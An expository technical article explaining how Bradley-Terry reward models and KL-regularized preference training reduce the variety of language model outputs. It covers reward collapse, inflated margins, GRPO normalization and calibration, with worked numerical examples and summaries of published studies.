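# How learned reward models narrow the outputs of language models

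## Reward models, the policies they train, and how variety is measured

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Its developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, a series of shorter stages. In one of these stages, they reward the model for responses that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. The best-known form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which generally makes answers more helpful but also tends to make them more alike.

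In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) took Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained it further on a public collection of human comparisons between chatbot replies. They then asked it for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. In both of the stories they print, a doctor named Amelia devotes herself to caring for her father, who is in poor health. The same name, gender and family relationship recurred across 100 stories.

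The prompt doesn't require any of this. A story about a Dr. Okafor and his sister would have met the request just as well. Training is meant only to make responses good, but it also makes them less varied, largely because of the scores they receive.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The standard pipeline has three steps after pretraining. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, which teaches it to answer questions instead of just continuing the text. The resulting model is usually the reference model, the starting point for the later steps.

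Annotators then compare responses to produce preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which one the annotator preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from a public dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A user asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, replies "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. The pair records that choice, but not how strong the preference was or whether accuracy, length or tone decided it.

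From many such pairs, developers fit a reward model: a network that gives a prompt and response a single score. They usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) into one number. Call that number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. To connect scores with choices, they assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

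P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This difference is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means an even split, a margin of 1 means that about 73% of comparisons favour the higher-scoring response, and a margin of 3 means about 95%. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change it. Pairwise data can identify only relative rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

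The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, is a probability distribution π over responses to each prompt. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref. The full objective is to maximize

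average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. How well it preserves variety depends on β and on the size of the margins.

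Preference training is now only one part of post-training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned reward model with a check, such as whether an answer is correct or a test passes. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Many different responses to a prompt are likely to be equally good on these qualities.

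A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward score.

### The optimum of the KL-regularized objective

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximize

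Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization:

Σ π(y) [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

Now write r(y)/β as log exp(r(y)/β) and merge the logarithms:

Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to one. Let Z be their sum over all responses, and define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

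The quantity to minimize is then KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, so we only need to minimize the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π_opt, which is the reference probability times exp(reward / β), normalized.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior, the reward provides the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Under this interpretation, the target is a whole distribution, so a policy that always gave the top-scoring response would not match it.

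For any two responses a and b, Z cancels and leaves a rule about odds:

π_opt(a) / π_opt(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the optimal policy, because the constant cancels. Doubling every margin, however, has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so a reward model with the right ranking but inflated margins still changes the policy.

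Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward, r(y) = β log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substitutes it into the Bradley-Terry loss. Z cancels again, so the loss contains only the policy and the reference model. One can then train the policy directly on preference pairs, aiming for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Slocum and colleagues used DPO, with β at 0.1, to train the model that kept writing about Dr. Amelia, so its reward scores are implicit in the policy itself.

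All this describes an ideal policy, π_opt. Actual training runs for a limited number of steps on a limited set of prompts, and it may stop well short of the optimum. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether results proved for π_opt also hold for trained models.

### Four responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model gives them scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the least likely response scores highest. At β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward) gives 0.400, 0.815, 1.478 and 2.009. Dividing each product by their sum, Z = 4.702, gives the optimal policy's probabilities.

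| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.007 | under 0.0001 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.173 | 0.041 | under 0.0001 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.314 | 0.203 | 0.0001 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 0.427 | 0.749 | 0.9999 |

At β = 1, a policy that always produces D does worse than the reference model. It earns a reward of 3, but its KL penalty is log(1/0.1), about 2.30, which leaves a net value of 0.70. The reference model has an average reward of 1 and no penalty, so its net value is 1. The optimal policy has an average reward of 2.08 and a penalty of 0.54, for a net value of 1.55.

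At β = 0.1, the rewards and their order are the same, but the other three responses have almost no probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would still choose C over D in about 27% of comparisons. Values this small are common. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default, and *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.05.

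### Measuring variety

Real prompts have too many possible responses for such a table, so researchers sample some and measure how much they differ. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and applied three measures that many later studies also use.

Distinct n-grams measures variety in wording. It counts the different n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in a sample, averaged over lengths from one to five. The raw count grows with the length of the text, but dividing it by the total number of n-grams favours short responses, because longer texts repeat themselves more. The commonly used version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), removes this bias by dividing the count by the number of different n-grams expected from uniform random drawing.

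Embedding distance measures how much responses differ in meaning. A separate network, often Sentence-BERT, converts each response into a vector, so that responses with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, so a sample of identical responses scores 0.

Entailment-based diversity measures variety in what the responses assert. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions within the sample raise the score and entailments lower it.

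Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, also measure variety with the Vendi score, which turns a table of pairwise similarities into an effective number of different responses. With 16 responses, it runs from 1, when all are the same, to 16, when no two have anything in common. In the four-response example, if A, B, C and D were wholly dissimilar, a very large sample from the reference model would score about 3.6. A sample from the optimum would score about 3.5 at β = 1, 2.0 at β = 0.5 and 1.0 at β = 0.1. Training at β = 1 would therefore change which responses dominate but barely reduce variety.

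Researchers can apply any of these measures to two kinds of sample. Per-prompt diversity compares several responses to the same prompt, then averages over prompts. Across-prompt diversity compares one response from each prompt. A model that always gave the same answer to a given question would have no per-prompt diversity, but its across-prompt diversity could be high because the questions differ. Low across-prompt diversity is a sign of habits that persist whatever the user asks, such as a stock opening or layout.

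The measures can also move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. On creative-writing prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the pretrained model to 0.80 for the final reasoning model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model's stories were much more varied by the first measure and much less varied by the second. The two Amelia stories likewise have different sentences but nearly the same plot. A claim that training "reduced diversity" therefore means little without the name of the measure.

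### Lost variety that nobody should miss

Training can reduce measured variety by removing wrong answers. If a model gets an arithmetic problem wrong in seven different ways and training corrects all seven, every measure of variety may fall even though the model has improved. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing. They computed embedding distance over all 16 responses and again over only the correct ones, then checked how much of the drop from the pretrained model remained among the correct responses.

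The share of the drop that remained among correct responses varied widely by task. It was 83% on instructions with checkable format requirements, 57–64% on mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two sets of short programming problems. Most of the drop on the programming problems therefore came from losing programs that did not work. The programming figures probably understate the loss of variety among correct programs somewhat, because embeddings of this kind are imprecise for code, and a comparison of program structure still found the reasoning model's correct solutions to be quite alike. The same calculation is not possible for the doctor stories, since there is no correct story to filter for.

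Not all the narrowing comes from rewards. In the same study, the reasoning model lost 62% of the pretrained model's embedding distance, averaged over 15 tasks, during supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of two other models. DPO then lowered the distance by another 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised it by 4. The version without explicit reasoning, whose fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources, lost 38% during fine-tuning and another 23 points during DPO. Comparing a finished assistant with its pretrained model therefore mixes several causes of narrowing. To isolate the effect of preference training, the right baseline is the reference model from which that training began.

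## Reward collapse: when every prompt gets the same spread of scores

How strongly the optimal policy favors one response over another depends on the difference in their rewards divided by β. Developers usually choose one β for a whole training run, so any difference between prompts has to come from the scores. A question about the capital of New Zealand has one right answer, so a good reward model would score each response either high or low. A request for a short story about a best friend has many decent answers, whose scores should vary gradually. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) showed in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* that training on rankings can erase this difference. Late in training, the scores settle into the same distribution for every prompt, which they call reward collapse.

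A collapsed reward model can still rank every set of responses correctly, even though the distances between its scores are uninformative. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) describes a different failure, in which the margin between two responses' scores depends almost entirely on the responses and hardly at all on the prompt. A model with that fault may misjudge familiar responses when they appear under a new prompt.

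### Why the prompt drops out

Suppose annotators rank n responses to a prompt from best to worst, and let r₁, r₂, …, rₙ be the reward model's scores in that order. Training maximizes the following sum, added up over all prompts:

Σ U(rᵢ − rⱼ), over all pairs in which i ranks above j

The utility U is an increasing function, so a larger gap in the right direction increases the sum. If U(z) = log σ(z) and each prompt has two responses, the sum is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed. Song and colleagues keep all scores between 0 and 1. Without such limits, the model could keep increasing the sum by widening the gaps between responses it already ranks correctly.

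If the network is flexible enough to give any score to any response in the training data, the scores for one prompt place no constraint on the scores for another. The total is therefore largest when each prompt's own sum is largest.

The sum for a single prompt contains only U and the n scores. It does not include the prompt's text or how much better the first response was than the second. The optimization problem is therefore the same for any two prompts with five ranked responses each.

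If U is strictly concave, meaning that each further increase in a gap adds less than the one before, the same problem can't have different solutions for different prompts. If two solutions had different gaps between scores, their average would give a higher objective value than either, so neither could have been the best. The gaps are therefore the same for every prompt, and the scores can differ only by a shift. Because U is increasing, the best scores also span the full range from 0 to 1, which rules out any shift. The training data determines only which response gets which score from a fixed list.

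### The fixed list for five responses

With five responses there are ten pairs, and the list is short enough to work out by hand. Take U(z) = z first. The best response comes first in four pairs, so its score counts +4. The second-best comes first in three and second in one, which makes +2. Continuing in this way gives

4r₁ + 2r₂ + 0r₃ − 2r₄ − 4r₅

The sum is largest when the top two scores are 1 and the bottom two are 0. The middle score has no effect and could be anything, because a straight line is not strictly concave.

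When U(z) = log z, no two scores can coincide, because U falls to minus infinity as a gap closes. Replacing each score r by 1 − r leaves the gaps unchanged, so the unique solution must have the symmetric form 0, a, ½, 1 − a, 1. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives 7a² − 7a + 1 = 0, and the root below one half is a ≈ 0.17.

The log-sigmoid utility of the Bradley-Terry model behaves more like a linear one. Suppose the top two responses both score 1, the middle one 0.5 and the bottom two 0. Lowering the second-best response slightly would open a gap below the best one, which raises total utility by 0.50 per unit of movement. It would also narrow the gaps to the three responses below, which lowers total utility by 0.38 for the middle one and 0.27 for each of the bottom two, or about 0.92 in all. The second-best response therefore stays at 1, level with the best.

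| Utility U(z) | Scores for five responses, best to worst | Limit for very long rankings |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1, 1, any, 0, 0 | half at 0, half at 1 |
| log σ(z) | 1, 1, 0.50, 0, 0 | point masses at 0 and 1, with a thin spread between |
| log z | 1, 0.83, 0.50, 0.17, 0 | Beta(½, ½), densest near the ends |
| −1/z | 1, 0.77, 0.50, 0.23, 0 | Beta(1, 1), which is uniform |

The last column gives the limiting distribution of scores as n grows. Song and colleagues derive it in closed form for families of power functions. For U(z) = −z^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the limit is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (1 + γ)/2. For U(z) = z^γ, with γ strictly between 0 and 1, both parameters are (1 − γ)/2. As γ approaches 1 in the second family, the scores concentrate near 0 and 1. Utilities that heavily penalise small gaps move the scores towards even spacing.

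Log-sigmoid has a finite slope at zero, so it penalizes small gaps between scores only mildly, and many responses can share the top or bottom score. For a response scored strictly between 0 and 1, the upward and downward pulls on its score must balance. This limits the density of scores in that range to ¼, so at least three quarters of the responses score exactly 0 or 1.

Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, in which case every increasing utility gives the preferred response a score of 1 and the rejected one a score of 0. A response naming the right president of South Africa would beat one naming a former president by 1, and a story about Dr. Amelia would beat another by the same margin even if the annotator preferred it only very slightly.

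### Two experiments and a proposed repair

Song and colleagues tested whether real networks come close to this limit. In one experiment they trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, as a reward model on 128 prompts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each prompt had five responses, which gave 1,280 pairs to compare in total. Over 10 epochs (passes through the data), the scores for different prompts converged towards a common pattern. A model of this size can easily fit that many pairs, so the experiment shows that collapse can happen under conditions that favour it.

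Their other experiment used response length as the reward, so the true reward was known. They took 8,192 questions and made several responses to each by cutting a long answer to different lengths. The lengths were spread almost evenly for "open-ended" questions and clustered around a short length and a long one for "concrete" questions. They also added a sentence to each prompt identifying its type. An ideal reward model would therefore have produced evenly spread scores for open-ended prompts and two clusters of scores for concrete ones. The reward model they trained was a DeBERTa V3 network.

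With a single fixed utility, the scores for the two types of prompt converged to the same distribution. That distribution was polarized with U(z) = z and nearly even with U(z) = −1/z. The prompt contained the information needed to tell the types apart, but using it would not have improved the objective.

Song and colleagues propose a prompt-aware utility, which uses a different U for different kinds of prompt. They used −1/z for open-ended questions and z for concrete ones. The two types then had different score distributions, both in training and on held-out questions.

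The repair requires labeling how open-ended each prompt is before training starts. In this experiment, the experimenters already had the labels because they had assigned the prompt types themselves. For ordinary data, annotators would have to add the labels, or a classifier would have to estimate them. Some prompts are also hard to label. For example, a request to explain photosynthesis in a sonnet requires correct facts but allows a great deal of freedom in everything else.

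### One beta for every prompt

Song and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these scores, so the effect of reward collapse on a policy is an inference from the formula for the KL-regularized optimum.

Suppose two prompts have five possible responses each, and the reference model gives every response a probability of 0.2. One prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand, and only one of its responses is right. The other asks for a story, and all five stories are about equally good. A collapsed reward model trained with U(z) = log z gives both sets the scores 1, 0.83, 0.50, 0.17 and 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy puts 84% of its probability on the top response and 15% on the next, for both prompts. It therefore gives wrong capitals too often and far too little variety in the stories. No single β suits both prompts, because raising it to 0.5 lowers the top response to 42% for both,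 and reducing it to 0.05 raises the top response to 97% for both.

The prompt-aware utility makes the stories less varied on these numbers, so it would not solve this problem. With U(z) = −1/z, which gives the evenly spaced scores that Song and colleagues wanted for open-ended prompts, the best story scores 0.23 higher than the next and gets 90% of the probability at β = 0.1. With U(z) = z, which they chose for closed questions, the top two responses tie and get about 50% each.

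The same thing happens with long rankings. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of the responses gets 63% of the probability. Under log-sigmoid, more than a third of the responses tie at 1 and share nearly all the probability. Evenly spaced scores may describe the relative quality of stories well, but a policy's variety depends on how many responses score within about β of the top. Open-ended prompts would need a narrower range of scores to protect variety, but every utility in the table spreads them from 0 to 1.

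Some training algorithms make the spread uniform even when the reward model does not. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Five stories with scores between 2.0 and 2.2 then produce updates as strong as five factual answers with scores between 0 and 10. If the standard deviation stayed fixed, dividing by it would be equivalent to multiplying β by it for that prompt, so the prompts with the closest scores would get the weakest restraint. (In real training, the standard deviation changes as the policy does.)

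*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when rewards are only 0 or 1, GRPO weights a small improvement on a prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the policy solves the prompt. The weight is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by √(p(1 − p)) and weights all prompts equally.

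Learned rewards add a further problem because their scores contain noise. When the responses in a group are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise, and the division enlarges it to the size of a real difference in another group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on trained policies. With a Bradley-Terry-style reward, removing the division raised the policy's win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of answer quality. It also raised two measures of variety, distinct n-grams and the number of distinct answers on the NoveltyBench benchmark. When the reward was sparse and free of noise, the division made little difference.

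This is the closest available test of whether prompt-specific scales matter to a policy, and the result suggests that they do. The result is also evidence against complete collapse in that reward model. If every prompt had had the same spread of scores, dividing by the spread would have done little more than change the size of the training steps.

### From ideal rankings to ordinary training

Song and colleagues' theorem describes a network that has fitted every ranking perfectly. Developers rarely train reward models to that point. They usually stop after a few epochs at most, on far more than 128 prompts, to avoid overfitting. Early stopping should prevent full collapse, which Song and colleagues say appears in the terminal phase of training. But stopping early doesn't put preference strength into the objective, so the margins depend on how quickly the network happened to fit each kind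 of pair.

That may still be informative, because networks tend to give similar responses similar scores, so a response that barely beats another should end up with a score close to the other's. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, measured how much preference strength a Bradley-Terry model picks up in this way. They generated random items with 20 attributes each, assigned them true utilities, and trained a small network on 50 comparisons. They computed the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the utility gaps, which is 0 if the network has learned nothing about strength and 1 if it has learned everything.

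In one version the better item always won, so the labels didn't directly show how large any gap was. The predicted gaps still had an average correlation of 0.53 with the true gaps over 100 runs. With half the data, the correlation was 0.34. The assumption that every score can move independently is therefore too strong, at least for small networks on smooth synthetic problems. But a correlation of 0.53 means that the predicted gaps account for only about 28% of the variation in the true ones.

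The theorem also assumes that annotators agree on the rankings. If many people compare the same two responses and 60% prefer the first, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 95% prefer it, the best margin is about 2.94. The model can thus learn how strong a preference is from how much annotators disagree, and enough repeated labels would remove the cause of the collapse. Large preference datasets typically have only one label per pair. When they have several, developers often keep just the majority's choice, which turns 60% and 95% into the same label.

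Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested how this affects reward models of realistic size. They used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, often for reasons of taste. For example, they split over a 356-word answer and a 53-word one to a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. If margins reflected the strength of people's preferences, they would be large for pairs that people agreed on and small for ties and divisive pairs.

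On MultiPref, a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model called Skywork gave its favoured response an average winning probability of 0.84 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.76 where most called a tie. A smaller Llama-3-8B reward model, which Zhang and colleagues trained on majority labels, averaged 0.79 and 0.66. Converted roughly into margins, Skywork's margin for ties was about 70% of its margin for agreed wins, and the smaller model's was about half. Training the smaller model on every annotator's label instead of the majority's lowered its probabilities to 0.67 and 0.58, which shrinks its margins for agreed wins and ties by similar proportions. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model with a different training objective, had average margins of 7.33 for agreed wins and 3.48 for ties.

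Divisive pairs looked even more like agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict annotators' average scores gave the divisive pairs a mean margin of 1.22, compared with 1.57 for agreed preferences and 0.86 for ties.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. Zhang and colleagues define the favoured response as whichever one the reward model scored higher, so even small random errors push the figure for a tie above 0.5. The models also distinguished ties from clear wins, which a fully collapsed model could not do. But they distinguished them much too weakly, and small errors do not easily explain Skywork's 0.76 for pairs that most people considered equal. Ordinary reward models seem to fall between full collapse and scores that track how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

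### Putting preference strength back

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, object to prompt-aware utilities because they require labels in advance and may fail on prompts with both open and closed parts. Their method learns a separate scale τ for each pair during training. The loss for a pair is

−τ log σ((r(preferred) − r(rejected)) / τ) + ρτ

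where ρ is a constant and τ must stay between a lower and an upper bound. If people prefer one response with probability p, the best margin is τ × log(p / (1 − p)), and τ goes to its lower bound when p is close to one half and to its upper bound when p is close to 0 or 1. With bounds of 0.1 and 5 and ρ = −0.4, a 60% preference gets a margin of 0.04 instead of 0.41, and a 95% preference gets 14.7 instead of 2.94. The method flattens near-ties and stretches clear wins.

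Hong and colleagues did train policies. On three simulated robot tasks, their loss led to higher returns than the standard one, for example 3,177 instead of 2,918 for a four-legged walker. They also built the loss into DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on summarization and dialogue. With Claude 2 as the judge, the resulting models beat the reference model more often than models trained with standard DPO did. In the summarization data, the learned scales were larger for pairs that annotators had judged with more confidence. None of these experiments measured how varied the policies' outputs were.

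In theory, the method can still lead to reward collapse. Each training pair has a single label, so τ has to adjust to the margin that the reward model currently predicts. Once τ takes its best value, the loss depends only on that margin. The loss is then a fixed utility, the same for every prompt, so the argument for collapse applies again. With one clean comparison per prompt and scores between 0 and 1, a sufficiently flexible network would still give every pair a margin of 1. The method can amplify what the network has already learned about preference strength, but it adds no new information.

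ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, sorts comparisons by a sign of how strong the preference is, such as how many annotators agreed. It then trains the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the preference appears stronger. On the MultiPref dataset, sorting by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and the time they took to answer was not a useful signal in this dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues left the effect on language-model policies to future work.

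Comparisons between responses to different prompts could also supply the missing scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. The paper focuses on annotation quality, but such comparisons would also undo the argument for collapse, which depends on treating each prompt separately. If annotators ranked responses to many prompts in one list, five equally good stories would be close together and receive similar scores, while right and wrong answers about New Zealand's capital would be far apart. However, the annotators would have to decide whether a fairly good story is better or worse than the correct capital.

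## Why Bradley-Terry training overstates how much better one response is

Suppose 60% of people would prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward margin of about 0.41, but estimating that margin takes many labels, and most pairs have only one. If the only annotator chose A, the pair has the same label as a pair on which everyone would choose A, and a flexible reward model will tend to give both pairs a large margin.

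### One label has no best margin

For a pair with a single label, the loss is −log σ(m), where m is the margin in favor of the chosen response. The loss is 0.51 at a margin of 0.41, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. It keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it.

If 100 people label the pair and 60 choose A, the average loss is 0.67 at a margin of 0.41 and 1.25 at a margin of 3, because each of the 40 labels for B contributes a loss of about 3.05 at the larger margin. These labels keep the margin small, but training on a single label has no such disagreement to limit it. The one annotator also has a 40% chance of picking B, in which case training pushes the margin in the wrong direction.

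Similar pairs can serve the same purpose as repeated labels. If the network can't tell 100 pairs apart and 60 of their labels favor the same kind of response, it fits the labels best by giving every pair a margin of 0.41. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves more generally that if people's preferences vary smoothly with the features of the text, the predicted probabilities of a suitably limited network converge to the true ones as the data grow, even if nobody labels a pair twice. Inflation therefore depends on how well the network can tell individual pairs apart and memorize their labels, which is easy for a network with billions of parameters.

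The same paper argues that the margins don't need to be right, since a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to identify good ones. That is true for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, but not for the KL-regularized optimum, which depends on exp(margin / β).

### What keeps margins finite in practice

The slope of the loss is σ(−m), which is 0.40 at a margin of 0.41, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. If each training step moved the margin in proportion to this slope, starting from 0, reaching 3 would take about 24 times as many steps as reaching 0.41, and reaching 6 would take about 18 times as many as reaching 3. Stopping after a few epochs therefore limits the margin a good deal.

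In a real network, how fast the margin between the chosen and rejected rewards grows also depends on the text. The reward is the product of a weight vector and the network's final hidden state (its internal representation of the prompt and response). In the four models that Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, the length of the weight vector stayed close to its initial value of 1. The margins grew mostly because the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses moved apart. The average distance between them rose steadily over a single epoch, and a few pairs ended up much further apart than the rest.

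If only the weight vector moved, a pair whose hidden states were twice as far apart would gain margin four times as fast. This distance reflects how differently the network represents two responses, which may be only weakly related to how strongly people prefer one of them. The long and short answers about necklaces, for example, could easily be far apart even though annotators were split between them. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) proposes reweighting the training pairs to offset the effect of distance.

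Regularization can also make the best margin finite. For example, adding 0.05m² to the loss gives a pair labelled once a best margin m of about 1.6. But that margin is the same whether 60% or 95% of people would agree with the label.

### When the KL penalty stops restraining the policy

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if everybody prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this only with an infinite margin. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. The penalty constrains the policy less as preferences become more one-sided.

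Bradley-Terry training can overstate how much better a response is when the preferences in the data are one-sided, even if people's actual preferences are not. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it about 51% of the time, and data from a single annotator will always be one-sided. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to using log-odds as the reward. Moving from a 50% to a 60% chance of winning a comparison adds 0.41 to the reward, and so does moving from 99% to 99.3%.

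They think DPO is more prone to this problem than training with a separate reward model, because DPO fits the policy directly to the labels. A separate reward model usually underfits the labels, which keeps its margins finite, and they consider this crucial for keeping the policy close to the reference model. The prediction of zero probability therefore doesn't apply literally to a separate reward model, though a milder version does. If the reward model gives a 60% preference a margin of 3, the margin is 7.4 times as large as it should be, and the KL penalty restrains the policy on that pair as if β were 7.4 times smaller.

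Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces log-odds with the probability itself. A response's reward is its chance of beating a response from a fixed comparison policy, so it can never exceed 1. The original experiments compared IPO with DPO on simple bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed options, so the results don't show how varied a language model's text would be.

### Why one beta cannot correct uneven inflation

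The KL-regularized optimum depends on rewards only through their ratio to β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Uniform inflation would therefore do little harm, because developers who choose β by trying several values would compensate for it without noticing.

Uneven inflation is harder to fix. Take two prompts, each with a pair of responses that divides people 60 to 40. On the first, the reward model has learned from many similar pairs and gives the right margin, 0.41. On the second, it has memorized one label and gives a margin of 2.03, five times too large. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favored response by 2.25 on the first prompt and by 58 on the second. Raising β to 2.5 reduces the 58 to 2.25, but it also reduces the factor on the first prompt to 1.18, so training has almost no effect there. Changing β also cannot correct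 a margin with the wrong sign.

### Calibration against benchmarks and against people

A reward model is calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins, find the gap between the average predicted probability and the actual win rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

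How much a reward model appears to overstate the margin depends heavily on what counts as winning. If the standard is how people vote, the model should give each response a 50% chance when voters are evenly divided. On a benchmark with a known better answer, that answer should get close to 100% in every pair, so large margins are correct whenever the model ranks the pair correctly. Most recent figures use benchmarks.

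*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to Bradley-Terry-style reward models. The models were trained on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels, using only training settings that kept expected calibration error (ECE) at or below 0.05 on validation data. On RewardBench, a public test of better and worse responses, two representative model sizes had ECEs below 0.1. The smaller one, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave many predictions near 50% but was slightly overconfident when its predictions were further from 50%. The paper attributes larger models' disappointing gains on its combined score for accuracy and confidence to overconfidence.

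Other models start with much worse calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7% on RewardBench for Qwen-2.5-32B, an open language model used as the baseline. Two reward models that predict probabilities for different quality grades had ECEs of 10.6% and 5.2%. They were also more accurate, at 81% and 91% compared with the baseline's 70%, so part of the improvement in calibration may come from making fewer mistakes.

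A reward model's scores can also be rescaled after training. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary user conversations, uses half of a benchmark's pairs to fit a slope and an offset that convert margins into probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half was under 3%. The same slope applies to every pair, so it can correct average inflation, as changing β can, but it can't correct differences in inflation between prompts.

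A reward model can have a low ECE despite such differences. Suppose it gives its favored response a 75% chance of being preferred on every question, but 55% of people agree with it on questions of taste and 95% on questions of fact. With equal numbers of each, the average agreement is 75% and the ECE is zero, although every margin is wrong. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) draws the same distinction for rankings in general, between a model whose probabilities are right on average and one whose whole predicted distribution is right.

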